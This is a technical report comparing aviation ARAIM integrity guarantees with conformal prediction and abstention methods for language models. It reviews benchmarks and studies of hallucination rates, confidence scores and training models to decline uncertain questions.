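The derivation assumes that the separations are within their thresholds. If one of them is not, the receiver has no basis for a finite bound, and by convention the protection level becomes infinite. An infinite level exceeds every alert limit, so a failed test and an excessive protection level have the same consequence: the receiver withholds the position for that operation. With this convention, the promise takes a simple form:

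P(|x̂ − x| > PL) ≤ permitted risk

The clause about passing the test has disappeared, because no error can exceed an infinite protection level.

The receiver can then try to exclude the faulty satellites and calculate a new protection level from the rest. In the algorithm of Blanch and colleagues, it also checks whether each of the new reduced solutions confirms that the excluded satellite was at fault. If a solution does not, the satellites left out of that solution also become suspect, and the receiver raises their prior probability of a fault. When the excluded satellite and the suspect satellite both have a prior of 10⁻⁴, the suspect's prior rises to 1, so the calculation treats it as certainly faulty. Raising the prior increases the protection level.

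A different rule applies when the residual test, which checks all the measurements together, finds too much disagreement even though every separation is within its threshold. Blanch and colleagues take this as a sign of a fault outside the list of modes. The receiver must then declare the protection level invalid and may not attempt an exclusion, because the calculation does not model that fault.

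### ARAIM in 2026

ARAIM is now part of the international standards, but its ground and aircraft equipment is still under development. ICAO announced in April 2025 that its Council had adopted technical specifications for ARAIM that uses two frequencies and several satellite constellations. According to ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025), the amendment took effect on 4 August 2025 and became applicable on 27 November.

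Berz expected horizontal guidance in about 2026, initially with the default values, and vertical guidance, including LPV-200, in about 2030. In September 2026 the United States and the European Union were still developing the message generators for GPS and Galileo, and standards bodies and manufacturers were working on the receivers. Manufacturers may use a different algorithm if they can certify that it is at least as good as the reference one.

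The vertical service comes later partly because a wrong bound is more dangerous there. In aviation, a violated error bound counts as "major" en route and "hazardous" on a precision approach, so the calculation needs much more scrutiny there. The horizontal service will also supply performance data for building the vertical one. Berz expects vertical guidance to need broadcast values instead of defaults, and perhaps more frequent updates.

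### Jackknife ARAIM

Under Berz's roadmap, two constellations on two frequencies would provide LPV-200 worldwide. Earlier simulations support this, but Yan and colleagues argue that those simulations used unrealistically small satellite errors. They measured the errors from three years of orbit and clock data and found that most satellites produce large ones more often than a normal distribution would predict. A normal distribution has to be very wide to cover such heavy tails, and a wider distribution makes the protection level larger.

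Jackknife ARAIM can work with other distributions. For a single suspect satellite, the receiver computes the position from the remaining satellites, predicts what the suspect's pseudorange should have been, and compares this with the measured value. The difference is a weighted sum of the individual measurement errors, so the receiver can calculate the distribution of the difference whatever distributions those errors follow. When the error models are the same, the test is equivalent to solution separation. The test cannot check an entire constellation, because without any of its satellites the receiver cannot determine the clock offset needed for the prediction. The method therefore keeps the solution separation test for constellation-wide faults.

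Yan and colleagues simulated one day at 288 locations around the world, with 24 GPS satellites and then with 24 Galileo satellites added. The table gives the share of the Earth's surface where the vertical protection level stayed below 35 metres for the stated part of the day.

| Satellites | Required availability | Normal error model | Heavy-tailed error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 95% | 15.2% | 88.6% |
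| GPS | 99.5% | 0% | 7.8% |
| GPS and Galileo | 95% | 0% | 62.6% |
| GPS and Galileo | 99.5% | 0% | 3.7% |

The better error model makes a large difference, but even with it, only a small part of the world would have LPV-200 nearly all the time. Yan and colleagues attribute the poor results with Galileo to the heavier tails of its error distribution. The two configurations also differ in the faults they allow for. The simulation sets the prior probability of a constellation-wide fault at 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the permitted risk, so the protection levels for GPS alone can be finite only because they leave out a failure of the whole GPS constellation.

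Computing time is another obstacle. On a laptop, the method took a median of 1.67 seconds per position with GPS alone, compared with 4.11 seconds for solution separation using the same heavy-tailed model. With Galileo added, the times were 60 and 63 seconds. An LPV-200 receiver has 6 seconds to raise an alert, so this implementation is far too slow when using both constellations, which is the case that matters most for ARAIM.

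### What the protection level promises

The promise concerns how often the bound fails over many approaches, not the probability of a dangerous error for one particular set of measurements. In the example with five instruments, suppose the largest separation is just below the 1.10-metre threshold. Ordinary errors almost never cause such a large separation, so a fault is a serious possibility. If there is a fault, and nothing is known about its size, the probability that the error exceeds 2.87 metres is about 1 in 5,000. The promise of 1 in 10 million still holds on average because such separations are so rare.

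The equation also describes a single moment, whereas the requirement covers an entire approach. According to *Advanced RAIM*, applying the limit for the whole approach to each moment is adequate for vertical guidance.

Within these terms, the promise holds for a fault of any size in any of the monitored modes, provided that:

- the list of modes includes every fault that could occur, or the budget has paid for those it leaves out;
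- the priors are no smaller than the true probabilities;
- satellites fail independently, except in the wide faults on the list, and no single cause affects several constellations;
- the error model is at least as pessimistic as the real errors, including the very large ones.

The receiver cannot confirm any of these conditions from its own measurements. If the true prior of each instrument in the example were 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the guarantee for the 2.87-metre bound would weaken to a failure rate of 1 in a million. A designer who suspected this could restore the original guarantee by assuming the higher prior, which would raise the protection level to 3.16 metres.

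## What do conformal prediction and selective answering guarantee?

A protection level depends on a list of possible faults and a prior probability for each. Nobody has such a list for a neural network, whose errors rarely have a separate cause like a runaway satellite clock. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that bounds a model's error without needing that list. It uses the model's errors on past cases with known answers, and sets the bound wide enough to have covered most of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as needing no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

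Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, as Angelopoulos and Bates recount in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The original version refits the model for every candidate answer. Most users prefer split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002 and leaves the trained model unchanged.

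### Split conformal prediction

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside n cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. These form the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model was badly wrong. For an image classifier, the score can be one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct class.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the permitted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
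4. For a new case, work out the score that each possible answer would have if it were correct. Output every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the system outputs every class to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.15. For a photograph that the model rates as 55% fox squirrel, 30% grey squirrel and 8% marmot, the system outputs fox squirrel and grey squirrel.

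When the answer is a number, such as a temperature, the output is an interval. One common score divides the size of the model's error by u, the model's estimate of its uncertainty for that case. The interval is the prediction plus or minus the cut-off times u. A protection level for ordinary errors is likewise a standard deviation times a multiplier. The receiver takes its multiplier from the tail of the normal distribution, whereas conformal prediction takes it from the ranking of past scores. If u is far too small on every case, the cut-off therefore grows to compensate, and the interval remains valid.

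### Why the coverage holds

The proof that the coverage is at least 1 − α requires only that the calibration cases and the new case be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable.

Take the n calibration scores together with the score of the new case's true answer, and suppose that no two are equal. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is no higher than the cut-off exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Therefore:

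P(true answer is in the set) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, this is 900/1,000, or exactly 90%. Rounding up adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, and tied scores can only increase it.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. If the scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the true answer 90% of the time, but they would be random selections of classes, large enough to reach that figure by chance. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore treat the choice of score as the main engineering decision. The size of the calibration set also matters. Pasche, Lam and Engelke point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) that when α is below 1/(n + 1), no score is high enough to serve as the cut-off and the interval becomes infinite. This is a serious obstacle to reaching aviation-like failure rates.

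The 90% is an average over both new cases and calibration sets, but a developer usually relies on one calibration set for every later case. For that set, coverage is the share of all future scores that fall below the cut-off, and it depends on which 999 cases the developer drew. Across calibration sets, coverage follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Most sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, but just under half give less than 90%, and the developer cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Using roughly the 915th score as the cut-off instead would give at least 90% coverage for about 95% of calibration sets.

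### From an interval to a decision

A prediction set is not yet a decision to answer or abstain. The aviation rule supplies one: give the prediction only if the interval extends no further than an alert limit on either side. If the system answers and its error exceeds the alert limit, the true value must lie outside the interval. The probability of that is at most α, so:

P(the system answers and its error exceeds the alert limit) ≤ α

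This guarantee is of the same kind as integrity risk and follows from the same reasoning as the protection level. It does not limit the error rate among the cases the system chooses to answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 intervals miss the true value, and the system answers only the 400 cases with the narrowest intervals. All 100 misses could be among those 400, which would make a quarter of the answers wrong.

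### Selective prediction

C. K. Chow gave the classic rule for abstaining in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, d for an abstention and 0 for a correct answer. If the probability of a correct answer is p, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer when p is at least 1 − d. With d = 0.1, it should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. The rule minimises the expected penalty if the probabilities are accurate, but neural networks' confidence scores are often inaccurate.

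Later methods kept the threshold but chose it using held-out data. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) started with a trained classifier and a target for its selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases it answers. They then used binary search to find a threshold that would meet the target with high probability. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) object in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that this search may fail to find such a threshold, because selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises.

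Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 5 wrong. If raising the threshold withholds 20 correct answers, 5 of the remaining 80 are wrong, and the selective risk rises from 5% to 6.25%. But raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong answers, so the joint probability of answering and being wrong is easier to control than the selective risk.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the conformal argument from coverage to any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Let w(λ) be the number of wrong answers that the system would give on the calibration set with threshold λ. The method chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

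(w(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new case as an error in advance. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the system may give up to 99 wrong answers on the calibration set.

To see why this works, imagine a developer who also knew the correct answer to the new question and chose the lowest threshold with an error rate of at most α over all n + 1 cases. Under exchangeability, the new case would be no more likely than any other to be an error, so its risk would be at most α. The real developer doesn't know the answer and always counts the new case as an error, which gives a threshold at least as high. Raising the threshold cannot add errors, so the real risk is also at most α, on average over calibration sets.

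### Learn then Test

Selective risk needs a different method. Angelopoulos and Bates give a version of Learn then Test for classifiers in which the developer tries thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. At each one, the developer counts the answers and errors on the calibration set and computes an upper confidence bound on the selective risk. The developer stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the target and uses the one before it.

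If a threshold produces 600 answers with 18 errors, the observed selective risk is 3% and the 95% upper bound is about 4.4%, so the threshold meets a 5% target but not a 4% one. Testing thresholds in a fixed order keeps the chance of choosing an unsafe one at or below δ, here 5%. This is because the procedure can't choose any unsafe threshold without first accepting the strictest unsafe one, and the chance of that is at most δ. The guarantee therefore holds for at least 95% of calibration sets, not just on average across them.

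Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply a similar idea to language models. They fix a list of K thresholds in advance and divide δ equally among them, much as a receiver divides its false-alert allowance among its separation tests. They then choose the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target. Dividing δ among 20 thresholds raises the bound for 18 errors in 600 answers from 4.4% to 5.5%, so that threshold no longer meets a 5% target. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable with this model and score.

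Dong and Shinnou report that the method controlled the error rate with seven language models. Their proof is sound for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, but their printed algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration scores and gives each one the full δ, so the proof does not cover it. They also state the result for exchangeable data, but the proof makes the stronger assumption that the cases are independent.

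### Conformal abstention for language models

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to language models that can say "I don't know". A language model can express one answer in many ways, so the probability of a particular wording is a poor measure of confidence, especially for long answers. They had Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, produce its most likely answer and ten more with some randomness, then asked the same model how many of the ten agreed with the first. The score is the expected number of matches, calculated from the probabilities the model gave each possible count. If the score is below the threshold, the system abstains.

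Tests of the method used 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 4,000 Temporal Sequences puzzles, which ask when a person could have gone somewhere, given where others saw them during the day. A fifth of each dataset served as the test set. The table gives the results with the largest calibration sets, 800 trivia questions and 3,200 puzzles. The last column is the joint error rate divided by the answer rate.

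| Dataset | Permitted joint error rate | Measured joint error rate | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 3.5% | 66.9% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 7.1% | 34.7% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 14.2% | 88.5% | 16.0% |

The joint error rate stayed within its limit in every row. On TriviaQA, halving the limit halved the joint error rate, but mainly because the system answered far fewer questions. A larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. With only 200 test questions, this increase could be due to chance, but the guarantee does not rule out a real one.

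A simpler score, which counts matches in whole numbers, did worse on TriviaQA. With a limit of 10%, the system abstained on every question. Even the strictest useful threshold, which requires all ten extra answers to match the first, must therefore have let through too many errors. This means that on roughly a tenth of the questions or more, the model gave a wrong answer and judged all ten extra answers to match it. As with the two instruments, comparing answers cannot detect an error they all share.

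The choice of score also affects how often the system can answer. On Temporal Sequences with a limit of 5%, both the expected number of matches and the probability of the first answer's wording kept the joint error rate below 4%. The system answered 67% of the puzzles with the first score and only 39% with the second.

With 10 or 15 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the system always abstained, because even with no errors on 15 cases the formula gives (0 + 1)/(15 + 1), or 6.25%. A simpler method, which chose the lowest threshold with a calibration error rate within the limit, did answer after 10 cases, but its average joint error rate was 7.9%.

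Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested variants that should keep the joint error rate within its limit for 95% of calibration sets. Some of the published figures for these variants cannot be right. With a limit of 10% and only ten calibration puzzles, one variant answered 99.6% of the test puzzles and got 12.3% wrong. Even if all ten calibration answers were correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 26%, so the variant should have abstained every time. There is probably a mistake in the code or the tables.

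All these error rates depend on an automatic comparison between the model's answer and the reference answer. For Temporal Sequences, the language model made the comparison. After checking 100 cases by hand, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues concluded that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than measured. If the measured rate is 3.5%, the true rate could be as high as 8.5%, which is above the 5% limit. Engineers who test a receiver at a surveyed point have a much better reference.

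### Fixing the answer rate instead

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that the joint error rate is the wrong thing to control. Users can see whether the system has answered, so they need to know how likely an answer is to be correct once they have it.

Their method starts from the answer rate. The developer sorts the uncertainty scores of n calibration questions and sets the cut-off so that the system will answer, say, 60% of new questions. The conformal proof applies directly, with "the system answers" in place of "the set contains the true answer". This step does not even require correct answers for the calibration questions. The next step does, and uses Bayes' rule:

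P(correct, given an answer) = P(answered, given correct) × P(correct) / P(answered)

Suppose the model answers 500 of 999 calibration questions correctly, and the system would give 600 of the 999 answers, of which 450 are correct. By this method, the probability that an answer the system gives is correct is then at least 74.8%.

That bound is barely below the observed share of 75% (450 in 600), because the derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. A random sample of 600 answers can easily be off by two percentage points, so the formula does not leave enough margin. A bound that held for 95% of calibration sets would be about 72%. Xu and colleagues found that the actual share of correct answers was above their bound at a wide range of thresholds, but they report this check for one model on one dataset.

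Xu and colleagues also propose a better score. A language model passes its input through many layers, each of which changes an internal vector. Part of each change comes from a component that researchers associate with stored facts. Xu and colleagues measure how much this component contributes, how far the vector turns, and whether the vector points in a direction typical of correctly answered questions. A small trained program combines these measurements with the model's own probabilities to produce the score.

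They tested it with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets of factual, reasoning and mathematical questions. With Gemma-3-4B, a correct answer had a better score than a wrong one in 71% to 86% of random pairs, depending on the dataset. With the model's probabilities alone, the figure was 53% to 71%. Across the datasets, an average of only 75.0% of the answers that the system gave were correct, even though 80% of each dataset had been used to build the score.

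### Joint and conditional error rates

The answer rate connects the two error rates:

joint error rate = answer rate × selective risk

If a system answers 60% of questions and 3% of its answers are wrong, its joint error rate, the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, is 0.6 × 0.03, or 1.8%. A system that always abstains has a joint error rate of zero but is useless. A limit of 1.8% would also permit a system that answers only 2% of questions and gets 90% of those answers wrong. Adding questions that the system always declines also lowers the joint error rate without making its answers more reliable.

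Integrity risk is also a joint probability, but in aviation it nearly equals the selective risk because the service is nearly always available. At 99% availability, a joint risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a risk of 2.02 × 10⁻⁷ among the approaches that go ahead. In the TriviaQA experiment with a 10% limit, the system answered about a third of the questions, so the selective risk was almost three times the joint error rate.

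The joint error rate is more useful to a hospital that sends every scan through a system and wants to limit the number of patients harmed per thousand scans, while a doctor who has just received an answer needs the selective risk. A developer can bound the selective risk by dividing the bound on the joint error rate by a lower bound on the answer rate. The answer rate is easy to monitor in use because measuring it doesn't require knowing which answers were correct.

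### How the terms correspond

When an AI system withholds a correct answer, the abstention resembles a needless warning. In the example for Xu and colleagues' method, the system withholds 50 of the 500 correct answers, or 10%. A satellite receiver's false alert is more specific, because it means that the test raises an alert although no satellite is faulty.

Conformal outlier detection, another method that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, comes closer to this. The developer scores a set of normal cases and uses the scores to set a cut-off that at most a fraction α of normal cases would exceed. Any new case that scores above the cut-off raises an alarm. In one of their examples, a filter set to flag at most 10% of harmless comments caught 70% of toxic ones. As with the receiver's residual test, the cut-off limits false alerts but does not by itself limit missed faults.

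| Satellite navigation | Nearest counterpart in AI | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection level | Half the width of a conformal interval, or the size of a prediction set | Loose. Both describe the current output, but the receiver's bound uses a model of faults, while the conformal one uses past errors and holds on average over cases. |
| Alert limit | The widest interval a user can accept | Close for numerical predictions. Loose for text, where most methods count an answer only as right or wrong. |
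| Integrity risk | The joint probability of answering and being wrong | Close, except that AI methods set no time to alert. |
| False alert | Abstaining when the answer was correct, or flagging a normal case as an outlier | Loose for abstention, which can be a response to a hard question rather than a suspected fault. Close for outlier detection. |
| Availability | Answer rate | Fairly close. Availability is a share of time, and the answer rate is a share of questions. |

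The confidence threshold λ comes from the calibration data and changes with the model and the score, whereas an alert limit is set for the operation, whichever receiver the aircraft carries. The threshold determines both the error rate and the answer rate, so a developer who sets a limit for one has to accept the resulting value of the other. Aviation authorities set separate requirements for integrity and continuity, and engineers can add satellites and better signals until a receiver meets both. The equivalent for a language model is a more accurate model or a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

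## How well do language models abstain today?

Conformal methods can limit the errors of any model, but a useful system also has to tell which questions it would answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

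### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

A model may answer each question or decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions to which the model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or giving a partial answer.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining costs nothing.

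The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. Selective risk is the chance that an answer it gives is wrong. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 20 in 40, or 50%, and its selective risk is 20 in 80, or 25%.

The table shows four leading models at high or maximum reasoning effort. The hallucination rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two if partial answers count as declining.

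| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | above 65% | 59% | at most 21 | at most 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |

The accuracy of Opus 5.5 can be calculated from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis gives only a rank for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second to Claude Fable 5.2 and so above Opus 5.5. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 50%, so the newer model guesses on a larger share of the questions it does not get right.

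Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025. Only four of the first 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a harder version, from which Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed the questions most models could already answer.

### Why models guess

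Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns none. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests therefore teach it to guess, however small p is.

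Their remedy is to subtract a penalty c for each wrong answer. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is more than zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence target t, the test needs the penalty:

c = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. This is Chow's rule on a different scale. For a target as strict as the LPV-200 integrity requirement, the penalty would be about five million. Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to include the target, so that a model can adjust to it.

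The net score on AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so it suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Other penalties change the ranking:

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | 29 |

A different model scores highest in each column. Carbon gives about 10 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and 2.5 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice when the penalty is below about 4 (a target below 80%). Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice of the two only for targets below about 36%. The table applies the penalties to answers from the ordinary test, and the models might abstain more if the instructions stated a penalty of 9.

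A penalty helps only if the model has a usable estimate of p and learns to compare it with the target. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on whether models learn to make this comparison. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for abstaining. Abstention rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 make answering worthwhile above 75%, 50% and 25% confidence, so the model trained with the lowest reward should answer far more questions.

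Loosening the target did not make the models answer much more often. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on three sets of factual questions, and in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the answer rates for the three rewards were within five percentage points of each other. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on the PopQA dataset, the rate fell from 45.5% with the strictest target to 38.2% with the loosest. A model that answered only when it had a better than 75% chance of being right would have a selective risk below 25%. With that target, the models' actual risk was above 25% in six of the nine combinations and reached 39% in one.

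TruthRL builds the target into the training without stating it in the question, so it does not directly test the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues also cite research that found it hard to change a trained model's answer rate through the prompt.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

A system can also leave the model as it is and apply a threshold to a separate confidence score. Semantic entropy is one such score. The system asks the model the same question several times with some randomness and groups the answers by meaning. If a share pₘ of the answers has meaning m, the entropy is:

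H = −Σ pₘ ln pₘ

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. The system abstains when the entropy is too high. Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that agreement among answers from the same model is not independent evidence.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing a question. They trained the probe on questions with known answers to predict whether the model would be right. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and on two sets of medical and biological questions.

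The table shows how often the score ranked the right answer as safer in random pairs of one right and one wrong trivia answer. An uninformative score would do so 50% of the time.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75% | 75% |
| Ministral 8B | 82% | 75% |

Neither score was better for every model, and the two were only moderately correlated. Entropy's weakness was clearest with Qwen3. On many questions, its answers all had the same meaning, so the entropy was close to zero, yet some of those answers were wrong. The probe's scores still varied across these questions and were often worse for the wrong answers.

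A confidence threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. Suppose 400 of a model's 1,000 answers share the highest score, and 60 of those 400 are wrong. The strictest threshold that still allows any answers leaves a selective risk of 15%, so a developer who wants a lower risk has to make the system abstain on everything.

Phillips and colleagues found a floor of this kind with Ministral on biomedical questions. With entropy scores, the system could reach a selective risk of 15% only by answering almost no questions. Thresholds that met a strict target on the calibration questions also gave error rates well above it on new ones. Combining entropy with the probe lowered the floor and brought the actual error rate closer to the target. This helped in most of their tests, but not reliably with semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where the models'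 low accuracy also made the probe harder to calibrate. The strictest target they tested was an error rate of 5%.

### Questions that have no answer

A model can give a wrong answer to a question that has a right one, or it can answer a question that has no answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether one score can detect both problems. The experiments used five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets. SelfAware mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. CREPE consists of questions posted on Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption.

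The table gives the range across the models, again as the share of random pairs that the score ordered correctly. The confidence score uses the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer.

| Score | Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false assumption (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 64–84% | 54–67% | 50–58% |
| Probe of the internal state | 59–88% | 97–99% | 69–73% |
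| Asking the model directly | not tested | 61–88% | 43–67% |
| The question's vocabulary alone | not tested | 87% | 59% |

Confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but poorly whether the question had an answer. The probe's near-perfect result on SelfAware is less impressive than it looks, because a simple classifier that saw only which words each question contained reached 87%. On CREPE, vocabulary helped much less, and the probe's result fell to about 70%. That was still better than any other score, so the models' internal states contain some information about false assumptions that their confidence does not reflect.

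Wagner then told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering. It objected to 74% of the questions with a false assumption, but also to 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave this instruction only if the probe flagged a problem, the figures fell to 42% and 14%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, as in the test, this raises the share of objections that are correct from 56% to 75%, much less than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner claims. If only a quarter of the questions had a false assumption, as in CREPE as a whole, half of the objections would still be mistaken.

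Wagner also set a separate limit for each kind of error, as in Learn then Test. The system could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable ones the model would get wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, a system with one threshold for the probe and another for confidence met both limits and still gave 12 of the model's 16 correct answers (75%), compared with 5 (31%) for confidence alone. That sample is small, and so were the samples used to verify the limits, with about 20 wrong answers per model. Even if the system had withheld all 20, the 95% upper bound on the share it lets through would be about 14%.

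In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to find out why models don't abstain more often when their internal state reflects that a question is unanswerable. Just before a model produced its first word, they compared its preference for words that begin an answer with its preference for words that begin an admission such as "unsure". The difference ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one in 81% of random pairs, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

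Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to about 5% of the components in a typical model. Components in earlier layers make the model increasingly likely to answer, and later ones make it more likely to abstain, but often not by enough to change the outcome. A small program that reads these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model itself and reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

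### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model to abstain. R-Tuning finds training questions that the model gets wrong and teaches it to answer them with "I don't know". TruthRL uses rewards instead. Either way, the trained model has a single answer rate, which makes it hard to compare with a system whose threshold the developer can adjust. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions.

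They then separated two ways of reducing errors:

wrong answers given = wrong answers before − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

Net corrections are the number of wrong answers that training makes right, minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. Dividing every term by the number of questions answered gives the selective risk. Zhang and colleagues call the contribution of net corrections "answering ability". "Distinguishing ability" is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have answered incorrectly.

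Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. A threshold withholds 300 answers, 250 of them wrong, which leaves 150 errors in 700 answers, a selective risk of 21%. A model trained to abstain also declines 300 questions, including 250 that it got wrong before training, but training has corrected 35 of its other answers. It makes 115 errors in 700 answers, a selective risk of 16%. Both methods abstain on the same number of questions that the original model got wrong, 250 out of 300 abstentions, so the improvement comes entirely from the corrected answers.

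The real results were close to this example. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy and 59.5% for one on the probability of the answer's wording. TruthRL's net corrections reduced the selective risk by a further 5.1 percentage points, which a threshold on the original model cannot do.

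Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and applied a threshold afterwards. With a probe as the score, these models had an average selective risk of 26.0% at the answer rates of standard TruthRL, which gives abstentions a reward of 0. TruthRL had 26.9%, and the original models with a probe had 31.5%. The small lead over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model designed to reason step by step. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. The more important advantage is that the developer can still move the threshold after training.

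Training for accuracy often made the models' own confidence signals less reliable, especially those of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe retrained on the updated model remained more reliable, so a developer who updates a model also needs to refit its confidence score.

### What fewer errors cost in answers

Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random would lower the hallucination rate, but Gemini 4 Argon must be doing better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. About 96% of the answers it gave on AA-Omniscience were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 96% of the whole test right by answering everything, whereas the most accurate model on the leaderboard before the release of Fable 5.2 got 68%.

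Argon and Opus 5.5 have different answer rates, so the test does not show whether Argon is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If Opus 5.5 withheld its least certain answers until its answer rate matched Argon's, it might make as few errors. A net score also hides differences in answer rate. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test, although Argon gave 13 fewer right answers than Astra and about 11 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

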